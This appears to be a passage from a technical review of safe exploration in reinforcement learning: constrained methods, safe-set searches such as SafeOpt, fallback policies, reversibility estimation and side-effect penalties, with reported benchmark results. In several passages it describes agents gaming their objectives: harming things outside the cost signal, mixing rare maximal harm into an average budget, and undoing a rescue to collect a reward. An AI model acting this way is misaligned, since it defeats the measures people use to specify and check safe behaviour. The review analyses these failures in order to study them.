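The trade-off remains. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe learning methods and one unconstrained method on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of 500 million steps per setting. A method counted as safe on a task if its final policy had a cost below 25 per episode. The table covers six of the eight methods. Its last column shows in how many of the 24 settings each method earned the highest reward among the safe methods.

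| Method | How it treats cost | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 | Best safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian price | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian price with damping | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
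| FOCOPS | Small policy changes with bounded cost | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |

Simply subtracting the cost worked on the easy tasks and mostly failed on the hard ones, as expected from Ray and colleagues' argument. The plain Lagrangian method was the most reliable but rarely earned much reward. P3O most often earned the highest safe reward but broke the limit in 29% of the settings. The level 1 figures overstate how well every method controls cost, because in two of the eight tasks even the agent that ignored cost ended with a cost below 25.

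Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far methods exceeded the budget during training, which the final scores don't show. In a task where a simulated humanoid must stay below a speed limit, every method they checked except FOCOPS exceeded the budget while learning, though all of them met it at the end. P3O exceeded it by more than 25 units on average over that training run. The damped Lagrangian method did better than the plain one wherever either went over budget. In two navigation tasks, every method exceeded the budget noticeably.

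Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. Similarly, losses in Chromaria grew faster as the criterion became stricter.

Agents that learned from camera images did worse on both counts. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful. On the other three, the constrained methods gave up reward without reliably staying within the limit.

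Liu and colleagues reduced the swings by changing how the policy learns. When the predicted cost of an action is above the limit, their program samples nearby actions and pulls the policy towards one with a lower predicted cost. It doesn't alter the action the agent takes, so it can't prevent a violation that is about to happen. On a navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium, a later benchmark similar to Safety Gym, the average final cost was 12.6, compared with 21.3 for an ordinary Lagrangian method, and the reward was 25.6, compared with 20.6.

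Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 16.7 around that average of 12.6. If no test episode had a cost above 25, the standard deviation could have been at most about 12.5, so some episodes must have gone over. Under a stricter limit of 5, one of the older Lagrangian methods finished a hopping task with an average cost of 390.

### Exploring safely before there is a task

All of these agents had a task reward, but an agent in an open-ended search may have none. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) studied that case mathematically in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*. Their agent first explores without a reward. It then receives an arbitrary reward function and must produce a good policy for it without exploring further. They scale rewards and costs so that neither can exceed 1 in an episode, and they call the agent's safety limit on cost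 τ.

They note that an agent that starts with no information will eventually break the constraint, so they make two strong assumptions. The first is that the agent knows the cost of every action in every state and only has to learn where its actions lead. The second is that it starts with a baseline policy whose average cost is below the limit by a known margin κ.

The algorithm, SWEET, repeats these steps:

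1. The agent runs its current policy, which at first is the baseline, and records what happens.
2. The program updates its model of the environment. For every policy, it calculates an estimated cost and an upper bound on the error of that estimate.
3. If the baseline's estimated cost plus its error is still too close to the limit, the agent keeps using the baseline.
4. Otherwise, the program considers all policies whose estimated cost plus error is within the limit, and picks the one with the largest error, because running it will teach the model most.
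5. Exploration stops when even the largest error among these policies is small.

Suppose τ is 0.3 and the baseline costs 0.1, so κ is 0.2. In the version for a finite number of states, the agent may leave the baseline once the baseline's estimated cost plus error falls below 0.2. If the estimate is 0.1 and the error is 0.15, the agent has to stay with the baseline. Once the error has shrunk to 0.05, it can try other policies. A policy with an estimated cost of 0.2 and an error of 0.08 is allowed, but one with an estimate of 0.15 and an error of 0.2 is not, despite its lower estimate.

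With high probability, every policy the agent runs meets the limit, including during exploration. This guarantee is much stronger than one that holds only at the end of training, but it depends entirely on the baseline and the known costs.

### What "nearly no additional" counts

The title refers to the number of episodes the agent needs. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and ε the shortfall in reward that the user will accept. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

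without a constraint: H S² A / ε²

with safe exploration: (H S² A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

The new quantity Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. Both bounds grow in the same way with the number of states and actions, and in that sense safety adds almost nothing. For a particular problem, though, the second bound can still be many times the first. In the example above, if some policy has no cost, Δ is 0.3, and with ε at 0.1 the second bound is about 14 times the first. If the later task has its own safety limit with the same gap, the factor is about 126. These are ratios of upper bounds, so the real difference may be smaller.

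The bound also doesn't cover how many states the agent visits. If even the best route reaches some state in only one episode out of 1,000, that state can add at most 0.001 to the average reward. With ε at 0.1, the agent can ignore it and still meet the guarantee. That is reasonable if the goal is a good average score, but an open-ended search may be meant to find such remote states.

The constraint itself forbids less than it seems to. Huang and colleagues define a policy as safe if its average cost is within the limit, and their proof uses mixtures that follow the baseline in some episodes and a riskier policy in others. With a limit of 0.3, the agent could follow the baseline, at a cost of 0.1, in seven episodes out of nine and do the maximum harm of 1 in the other two:

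(7/9) × 0.1 + (2/9) × 1 = 0.3

This mixture counts as safe. As long as the baseline uses less than the full budget, no state is off limits, and the agent can learn about dangerous places by visiting them rarely. If a rule banned a state outright, the agent would never see it. The theorem doesn't cover such a rule, because the theorem requires a limit above zero and a baseline that stays below that limit by some margin.

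### Measuring coverage and violations together

Few experiments have tested exploration without a task under a cost limit. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) notes that theoretical work on entropy-based exploration has generally left out constraints, and it lists only a few experimental studies. One of these, *CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023), plots coverage and cost side by side.

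Their agent maximises the entropy of the states it visits, which is high when the agent spreads its time evenly over many states. The program estimates entropy from the distances between each visited state and its nearest neighbours, which are also the basis of a novelty score. Yang and Spaan prefer entropy to a curiosity bonus because a bonus that fades affects how the agent learns but not its final policy. A penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average harm below the limit.

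They compared four agents in five simulated worlds, with ten runs each. The first maximised entropy and ignored cost. It explored the most, including the dangerous areas, and exceeded the cost limit. The second had the same kind of cost limit as CEM but was rewarded only for varied actions, and the third also received a curiosity bonus for states far from their neighbours. Both learned to be safe. The curiosity bonus generally widened exploration, but both agents explored poorly in three of the five worlds, including the two most complex. Only CEM, the fourth agent, ended up exploring widely while keeping its cost within the limit.

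The curiosity bonus was therefore compatible with a budget, but the agent met the limit partly by avoiding safe places. Maps of three of the worlds show gaps in the safe areas that the two cautious agents should have covered. The entropy scores alone could not have shown these gaps, because they count time in a hazard as coverage. For the same reason, only part of the difference in entropy between CEM and the unconstrained agent is collateral loss.

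Yang and Spaan then used the trained agents as guides for new agents that did have a task. With the reckless guide, a new agent quickly earned high rewards but was hardly safer than one that learned alone. With the overcautious guide, it stayed safe but earned less than it would have without a guide. With the CEM guide, it did well on both reward and safety.

### A guide that learns where harm is allowed

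*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes the guiding method, SaGui. The guide trains in a simulator or laboratory where violations are acceptable. It receives costs and a bonus for the distance it moves at each step, but no task reward. A second agent, the student, then learns the task in the real environment.

The guide helps the student in two ways. First, the student earns extra reward for acting as the guide would. The weight of this reward depends on the Lagrange multiplier, so the student imitates the guide closely while its own policy is too unsafe and becomes more independent as it gets safer. Second, the student starts each episode, but the guide takes control at the first unsafe event and keeps it until the episode ends.

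In three navigation tasks built with Safety Gym, SaGui with this takeover rule stayed within the cost limit throughout the student's training. The only other method to do so had an expert policy already trained on the target task. Agents that learned from scratch broke the limit early, as did agents that trained in advance and then simply continued on the new task. The student also broke the limit early if it acted alone from the start. Training was safe when only the guide acted, but the student did not learn a safe and effective policy of its own.

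Students also learned faster when their guide explored more widely. A guide without the distance bonus was just as safe but stayed in a smaller area, and its students needed more practice to perform well.

The guide takes over only after an unsafe event. At one such event per episode, 10,000 episodes would still contain 10,000 of them, so the method suits harms that a robot can survive. It also moves much of the harm to the guide's own training, which Yang and colleagues leave out of their results, reasoning that one guide can serve many students. That is fair if the guide trains in a simulator, but if it trains on laboratory robots, the total should include its collisions.

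Their safety guarantee requires that any given policy cause the same amount of harm in both environments. If the laboratory has no staircase, the guide will not have learned to avoid one, so handing control to the guide at the top of the stairs will not make the student any safer.

### Harms outside the budget

An agent only has to budget for harms that appear in the cost signal. In Safety Gym's easier navigation tasks, for example, the room contains a vase, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost signal, so an agent could knock it over in every episode and still finish with a cost of zero. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints merely move the problem from writing a correct reward to writing a correct cost. They reply that a program can learn costs from people's judgements, just as it can learn rewards.

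Agents can in principle learn to stay safe without being told the constraints, but this is still unreliable. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trains agents from examples of expert behaviour. On a task in which a robot car has to press the right button among moving obstacles, its method cut the average cost by 76%, to about 70, which is still nearly three times the usual limit of 25.

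An average can also hide a rare but severe failure. If episodes last 1,000 steps, an agent that behaves perfectly in 39 episodes and spends the whole of the fortieth in a hazard has an average cost of exactly 25. Ray and colleagues mention constraining the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, which would catch this agent because its worst 5% average 500. *SB-TRPO* (2025) is stricter, setting the cost limit to zero and scoring each method by the probability that it is safe. Even these measures miss a failure that doesn't occur during testing. If a failure happened once in 10,000 episodes, the 128 test episodes that Tomilin and colleagues used would have about a 1% chance of including it.

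The agent can still do harm while it learns what is costly. It has the least data for estimating cost in unfamiliar places, and a novelty bonus sends it there. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) warns that an agent that underestimates cost may explore unsafe regions too much. The paper adds an intrinsic cost that discourages the agent from returning to high-cost regions it remembers. The memory contains only regions the agent has already entered, so this can reduce repeat visits but not prevent the first one. To prevent the first visit, a method must require safety at every step or block individual actions before the agent takes them.

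## Exploring outward from what is known to be safe

An agent that stays within a cost budget may still do serious harm, as long as it does so rarely. A stricter approach requires that, with high probability, every trial is safe. The search starts from something known to be safe and tests only candidates that the results so far show to be safe, so the known safe area grows gradually.

### The safe-set method

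The standard algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It suits problems with separate trials, such as testing the settings of a medical device one at a time. The user supplies a list of candidates, a safety threshold, at least one seed candidate known to be safe, and a number L that limits how fast safety can change. A candidate's safety margin is the amount by which it clears the threshold, and the margins of two candidates may differ by at most L times the distance between them.

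The program also needs a statistical model to predict the margins of untested candidates. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, which gives each candidate an estimated margin μ and a standard deviation σ that is small near tested candidates and larger far from them. The program assumes that the true margin lies between μ − βσ and μ + βσ, where a larger β means more caution. The lower end is the pessimistic bound, ℓ. Each round has four steps:

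1. The program updates the model with the latest result and recalculates the bounds.
2. It adds a candidate x′ to the safe set if some candidate x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ 0.
3. Within the safe set, it finds the candidates that could still turn out to be the best, and those that could enlarge the set if their margins were as high as the upper bound allows.
4. It tests the candidate from step 3 with the widest range between its bounds.

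If the assumptions hold, the whole run contains no unsafe trial, with a probability that the user chooses in advance, such as 99%.

In step 4, the program sometimes tests unpromising candidates because they could enlarge the safe set. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a version that always tested the most promising safe candidate, using 100 random artificial functions and 100 starting points for each. The simpler version did worse on average. It sometimes skipped poor candidates at the border of the safe set and so never found the better ones beyond them. A safe search therefore needs a rule for testing these stepping stones even when they look unpromising.

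### How far one result reaches

Suppose each candidate is a single number, such as a motor setting, and L is 2. The seed is at 0 and has a margin of 0.6. At a distance of 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so every setting from −0.3 to 0.3 is safe. If measurement noise lowers the pessimistic bound on the seed's margin to 0.4, only settings from −0.2 to 0.2 can be certified as safe.

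Leaving noise aside, the program might test 0.3 next. If the margin there is 0.5, the safe set extends another 0.25, to 0.55. If the margin is only 0.1, the set extends another 0.05, to 0.35. The search therefore takes longer steps where the margin is large and shorter ones where it is small.

### Safe regions the search can't reach

The same arithmetic shows that SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe gap. Suppose that settings up to 1 are safe, settings between 1 and 1.2 are unsafe, and settings from 1.2 to 2 are safe again. At 0.9, the margin can be at most 0.2, so a test there certifies at most the next 0.1, up to the edge of the gap at 1. A test at 0.99 certifies at most the next 0.01, which also ends at 1. More trials or a narrower gap wouldn't help. With two or more settings to adjust, the search may find a safe path around the gap, but not if unsafe settings surround the second safe region.

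This is the main way the method limits creativity. In the earlier example with two permitted islands, a search could get from one to the other by testing forbidden candidates on the way, but SafeOpt never deliberately tests a forbidden candidate.

The usual scores don't measure this loss. Sui and colleagues judge SafeOpt against the best candidate it could reach from the seed, rather than the best safe candidate overall. On their artificial functions, an unrestricted search did better on average than that reachable best. They also report coverage as a percentage of the reachable set, so a search could score 100% and miss every safe island outside that set. Measuring collateral loss requires dividing by the total number of safe candidates, which is possible only in an artificial problem or with a complete data set.

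A test on film ratings illustrates the loss of variety. The program had to recommend films to a user without suggesting any that the user rated below the overall average. For one user, it started from *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt then suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. The unrestricted search suggested *Star Wars*, *Men in Black*, *A Close Shave* and *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, the last of which was below it. Sui and colleagues observe that the unrestricted search makes more varied recommendations.

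SafeOpt is fairly well suited to searching for variety within the region it can reach. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that it expands the safe set in all directions, including those already known not to contain the best candidate. That wastes trials if the user wants one best answer, but those directions may still be worth exploring in an open-ended search.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) can reach some safe regions that are disconnected from the starting one, provided a program can monitor the machine and interrupt a trial. It was tested on a real Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm that has to keep a pole balanced. The program first ran SafeOpt for 20 trials, which stayed in the starting region. It then spent 100 trials learning which positions and speeds a known controller could recover from. After that it tried controller settings from any region, and switched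 to the known controller whenever the pendulum came too close to the edge of the recoverable states. It had to cut most of these trials short, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, without ever dropping the pole.

Another method, which discouraged failures without forbidding them, found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. The safe search needed many more trials but avoided the failures. Its rescue works only if the program can detect harm early enough to stop it, which is possible with a tilting pole but not with an injected drug.

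### Machines in motion and learned models

For a moving machine, safety depends on its current state as well as on its controller. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines the safe states as those from which the current policy will always bring the machine back to a goal state, such as a pole standing upright. The paper identifies these states using a Lyapunov function, which resembles a measure of energy and is zero at the goal. If the policy lowers the function's value at every step from every state below some level, a machine that starts below that level will stay below it.

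The program doesn't know exactly how the machine will move, so it requires the number to fall even under the pessimistic prediction. It then tries the action it is least sure about among those whose worst predicted result is still in the safe region. Each result improves the model, which lets the program enlarge the region. On a simulated pendulum, the program started from a model that underestimated the mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown and the policy had improved greatly, without any falls. However, the check covers a grid of all possible states, which becomes impractically large for a machine with many joints.

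*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) drops the grid to handle larger problems, including control from camera images. It learns a model of the environment and tracks how uncertain that model is. A policy counts as safe if its average cost stays within a set limit even under the worst model that fits the data. This condition is weaker than SafeOpt's, which every trial has to meet.

ActSafe first explores without a task. Its intrinsic reward is the model's uncertainty, so it picks the safe policy that should lead through the least familiar situations. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to the task's reward. The first stage matters because the data needed to show that a good policy is safe may come from places that offer no reward. In three simulated navigation tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued only the task reward, and it exceeded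 the safety limit once.

In small simulated tasks with a Gaussian process model, ActSafe had no safety violations during ten episodes of exploration. A version that used the model's average prediction instead of its worst case was unsafe. Because of its caution, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the unsafe methods. In the tasks with camera images, As and colleagues allowed 200,000 steps of data collection before enforcing safety, because a neural network with random settings can't predict danger. Those steps were less than 5% of the data, but a real robot could have harmful accidents during them.

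### A cautious policy to fall back on

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a complete policy that is cautious but not very good, which they call the prior. It can come from a simulator or from old recordings. Their algorithm, SOOPER, trains a more ambitious policy and uses the prior as a fallback. Before each action, the program checks this condition:

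cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the action and then following the prior < budget

The pessimistic cost is a prediction plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has used 10, ignoring the discount SOOPER applies to later costs. If the agent takes a new action and the prior then takes over, the predicted further cost is 8. With an uncertainty penalty of 5, the total is 23 and the agent may take the action. With a penalty of 9, the total is 27 and the prior acts instead. The prior therefore takes over before the predicted harm, whereas the guide in the previous section's method took over only after an unsafe event.

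The new policy trains inside the learned model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior would have to take over, and the policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have collected from that point. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering a takeover whenever it can safely collect more reward by itself.

SOOPER also combines ActSafe's two stages into one. At each simulated step, the policy receives:

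task reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand) × model uncertainty

The first weight encourages the agent to look for higher rewards among the policies it can already use safely. The second encourages it to collect data that will make more policies pass the safety check. Both multiply the same uncertainty, so in practice they form a single bonus, and the agent keeps working on its task while it enlarges the safe set. In a task where a moving cart has to swing up a pole, the agent earned less reward over the course of training if the bonus was too small or too large.

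Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, such as walking, swinging up the pole and driving a car around obstacles. They trained each prior in a simulator with different physics from the test environment, to imitate the move from simulation to reality. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also has a fallback, and with CRPO and a primal-dual method, two common methods for training under a cost limit. All of them started from the same prior. Only SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on every task. On each task, it also matched or beat the reward of any other method that stayed within the limit.

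They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while the program steered it 60 times a second. Over five repeats, the car stayed within the cost limit throughout and ended with about twice the prior's reward. The experiment also worked with a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. These are strong results for learning on real hardware, but the limit applies to average cost, so the car may still have touched a tyre. The cost of a collision rises with the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch adds little.

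The quality of the prior affects how much the agent can discover. When Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, agents learning from scratch failed within 200 episodes, even with a safe fallback. An agent that started from the old policy but used simple braking as its fallback stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. In another task, SOOPER reached the best performance from three priors that differed in caution, so a cautious prior need not limit the final result. But all of these tasks had a reward to maximise, and the experiments didn't measure how many different behaviours the agents found.

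### When the assumptions fail

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on its confidence bounds, but users often replace the formula for β with a fixed number because the formula makes the search too cautious. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 in their pendulum experiment, and Baumann and colleagues used 3. Neither pendulum fell, but Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that this shortcut can be dangerous. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function with each of three settings, all using a correct value of L.

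| How the program set β | Runs with an unsafe trial, of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Proper formula, complexity limit too low | 1,338 |
| Proper formula, correct complexity limit | 0 |

The chosen safety level of 99% would have allowed about 100 unsafe runs. The proper formula needs an upper limit on the function's complexity, a quantity that is larger for functions with many sharp bends. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to work out this limit from practical knowledge of a machine or a patient. Simply setting it very high can make the bounds so wide that the search never leaves the seed.

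They propose a version called LoSBO, which decides what is safe using only L and a limit E on the measurement error:

measured margin − E − L × distance ≥ 0

In the earlier example, with a measured margin of 0.6, an L of 2 and an error of at most 0.1, this certifies settings up to 0.25 away. If both limits are correct, no trial can be unsafe, however wrong the statistical model is. The model now affects only how well the program explores, so the user can adjust it freely.

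If L is too small, the guarantee fails. If safety can actually change by 4 per unit of distance, a setting 0.25 away could have a margin of −0.5 even though the program has certified it. The user can't find L by experiment, because those experiments would have to be safe too. L has to come from knowledge of the machine, with some allowance for error, and a larger allowance makes the search slower.

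Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, a kind of noise that their theory doesn't cover, and SOOPER still stayed within its limits on all the simulated tasks. They attribute this to sufficiently cautious priors. But like a cost budget, these methods can't prevent harms that the safety measure leaves out.

### Text and code

To use SafeOpt on text or programs, someone would need a way to measure the distance between any two of them and a limit on how much harm can change over that distance. The film test is the closest example, since films have no natural distance between them either. Sui and colleagues derived one from other people's ratings, which they used to describe each film with 20 numbers. That works for films that many people have already rated, but programs newly written during a search have no ratings.

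Counting changed characters would give a distance between programs, but no useful limit L on how much the safety margin can change per edit. A script that deletes files older than 30 days differs by only a few characters from one that deletes files newer than 30 days. If a single edit can lower the safety margin by 100, L must be at least 100, so a program's margin of 0.6 guarantees safety only within 0.006 edits, a range that contains no other program. Distances based on meaning have a similar problem, because a correct dose and a fatal one can appear in nearly identical sentences.

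The fallback design may carry over better, because its check doesn't compare outputs with one another. A coding agent could have a fixed, cautious procedure that takes over when the predicted harm of the next command is too high. The mathematical guarantee would not carry over, since it also assumes that similar actions have similar results. The agent would need a reliable estimate of harm for commands it has never run. The cautious procedure would also have to work from whatever state the last command left, and there may be no safe state to return to if that command deleted the only copy of a database.

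## Penalising steps that cannot be undone

A rule against irreversible steps would cover harms as different as deleting the only copy of a database, breaking a vase and wrecking a robot, along with many that nobody has thought of. Cost budgets and safe sets require someone to define harm, but this rule only requires the program to judge whether it could get back to where it was. That makes the rule attractive in open-ended search, where the designer can't predict what the search will come across.

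An action's degree of reversibility is the highest probability with which any policy could return the agent to the state where it took the action. It is 1 if the agent can always get back and 0 if it never can. An exact calculation would have to consider every policy, so in practice programs estimate it from experience.

### Learning which way events run

The order of events can suggest whether a step can be undone. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) uses the example of a glass that falls off a table. In every recording, the glass is on the table first and in pieces on the floor later. A rubber ball bounces back up, so it is on the floor before it is at table height about as often as after.

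*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for detecting irreversible steps. A program picks two observations from the same recording, no more than a set number of steps apart, shuffles them, and trains a neural network to tell which came first. Nobody has to label anything, because the recording shows the order. If the network is nearly certain of the order, the program treats the step from the earlier observation to the later one as irreversible. The user sets how certain the network has to be.

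Let ψ be the probability that the state before an action also appears after the state the action led to. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that ψ is at least half the probability that the agent returns to the earlier state under its current policy. If ψ is 0.05, the agent therefore returns at most 10% of the time.

That result depends on what the agent actually does, so an ordinary door looks like a one-way door if the agent never turns back. The method therefore needs an agent whose behaviour keeps changing and stays partly random. If the agent takes every available action with a probability of at least ρ, then ψ is at least ρᴷ/2 for any action that the agent could undo in K steps. With ρ at 0.1, this minimum is 0.005 for two steps but practically zero for 17, so an action that takes many steps to undo can look irreversible. A novelty bonus probably makes the problem worse, since it rewards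 the agent for moving on to new states.

### A penalty or a filter

The estimate has two uses. Reversibility-aware exploration subtracts a penalty from the reward when a transition looks irreversible. Reversibility-aware control filters actions before the agent takes them. If the chosen action looks too hard to reverse, the program keeps drawing others from the policy until one passes.

Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the penalty on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but an agent that explores at random soon takes one and wastes the rest of the attempt. With the penalty, a standard learning agent scored visibly higher and consistently solved all 1,000 levels. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one irreversible push, for instance to reach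 a target next to a wall, so a filter that blocked every irreversible action would have made those levels impossible to solve.

The filter worked well on tasks that needed no irreversible step. In one test, an agent could reach its goal along a stone path or across grass that turned brown when stepped on. With the filter, it learned more slowly but reached the goal without spoiling any grass during training. In another test, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 50,000 steps. Two standard learning agents managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. With the filter at a suitable threshold, an agent that otherwise acted at random lasted the full 50,000.

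In both tests, however, the classifier had already learned from recordings of a random agent. In the pole task, that agent failed after about 20 steps on average. The filter's protection of the second agent therefore depended on the random agent's earlier failures, which are acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real machine.

### Asking a person for help

A person can sometimes easily undo a step that the agent can't, for example by picking up a mug that a robot arm has knocked off the table. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a method for such cases. The agent learns to avoid getting stuck, and asks for a reset when it judges that it is stuck.

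PAINT learns which states are irreversible by asking a person, and uses binary search to keep the number of questions small. A stuck agent stays stuck until somebody helps, so each recording has a reversible part followed by an irreversible one. The person first judges the state in the middle. If the agent was already stuck there, the change came earlier, and otherwise it came later. Repeating this on the half that contains the change locates it among 1,000 states with about 10 questions. In a simulated maze with trenches, 3,260 answers were enough to label 200,000 states.

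PAINT trains a classifier on the answers, and the agent asks for help when the classifier estimates less than a 50% chance that the current state is reversible. This request comes after the apparent mistake, so PAINT also discourages the mistake itself by giving irreversible states a lower reward than any the environment offers.

In simulation, a robot arm learning to place a mug needed 80 resets and 1,021 answers, and one learning to insert a peg needed 124 resets and 2,083 answers. That was roughly one reset every 25,000 steps. Reversibility-aware exploration, which used a similar rule for requesting resets, needed many more. A simulated cheetah robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets.

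Two features of PAINT would cause trouble in an open-ended search on real equipment. First, after the agent judges that it is stuck, it can act at random for a while to collect more examples of irreversible states. Those random actions are harmless if a mug is on the floor, but they could do damage if a pipe is leaking. Second, in the maze, the classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places the agent could have left. Xie and colleagues count this as an advantage because the agent wastes less time exploring, but an open-ended search would miss places it is supposed to explore.

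### Counting returns and rolling back

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, replace the classifier with a count. After each action, the program watches whether the agent gets back to the earlier state within K steps. It sets y to 1 if so and to 0 if not, and updates its estimate Φ for that action in that state:

Φ ← (1 − α) × Φ + α × y

With α at 0.01, one return raises an estimate from 0.10 to 0.109. The program then subtracts λ × (1 − Φ) from the reward, so the agent earns less for actions it rarely comes back from.

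They also added rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than the agent expected. They tested the parts separately in two small simulated worlds, with 100,000 episodes for each version. In one, the agent walks beside a cliff, and in the other it drives a taxi and loses points for picking up or dropping off a passenger illegally.

| Version | Cliff: reward | Cliff: falls per episode | Taxi: reward | Taxi: illegal actions per episode |
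|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.033 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.069 |

Rollback produced the entire gain, and the penalty alone made results slightly worse. In the taxi world, the penalty seems to have discouraged harmless moves as well as bad ones.

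The fall in accidents is also less impressive than it looks, because the rollback-only taxi apparently still tried illegal actions about as often as the ordinary taxi, and the program erased them. It used 110.3 rollbacks per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions the ordinary taxi took. Outside a simulator, each of those actions would have happened before anyone could reverse it. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may have no way of restoring the previous state.

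The best settings also differed between the worlds. Assuming at first that almost every action was irreversible worked best beside the cliff, while the opposite assumption worked better in the taxi world. Someone starting an open-ended search may not know which kind of world the search will enter.

### Penalising the loss of options

Asking only whether the agent can return treats a broken vase and a hundred broken vases as equally bad. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead measure how much the agent has put out of reach:

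d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(c, x), 0)

The sum runs over all N states x. R(c, x) is 1 if the agent can get from its current state c to x, and 0 if it can't. (Another version gives partial credit that shrinks as the journey gets longer.) The state b is a baseline. The agent receives its reward minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

In a test with a box in a corridor, the agent could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. The agent could move the box back after pushing it aside, but would end up on the other side of it, so neither push allowed an exact return to the earlier state. A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline was therefore the same for both pushes, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer route, because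 a box in the corner rules out many more arrangements.

The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of measure. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes that people want. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. This baseline caused a different fault when the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty treated an intact vase as a deviation. With many versions of the penalty, the agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

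Krakovna and colleagues got the best results by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. They also projected both states forward so that the penalty covered delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. This baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

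Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is impractical outside tiny worlds. Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a few auxiliary goals and penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the formula:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

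R is the task's reward, n is the number of auxiliary goals and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still get if it pursued goal i from then on. If there is only one auxiliary goal and breaking a machine lowers its Qᵢ from 5 to 3, the penalty is 2λ. The auxiliary goals don't have to mean anything to people, because destroying things tends to make many goals harder to reach.

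Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, had said that both penalties needed more research before they would work in worlds of that size. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, and the side effect measured is damage to green cells, which does not affect its reward. A single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, was enough to reduce the damage on all four tasks. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

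| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |

A simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state led to fewer side effects in some static tasks. But when cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned nothing and wandered.

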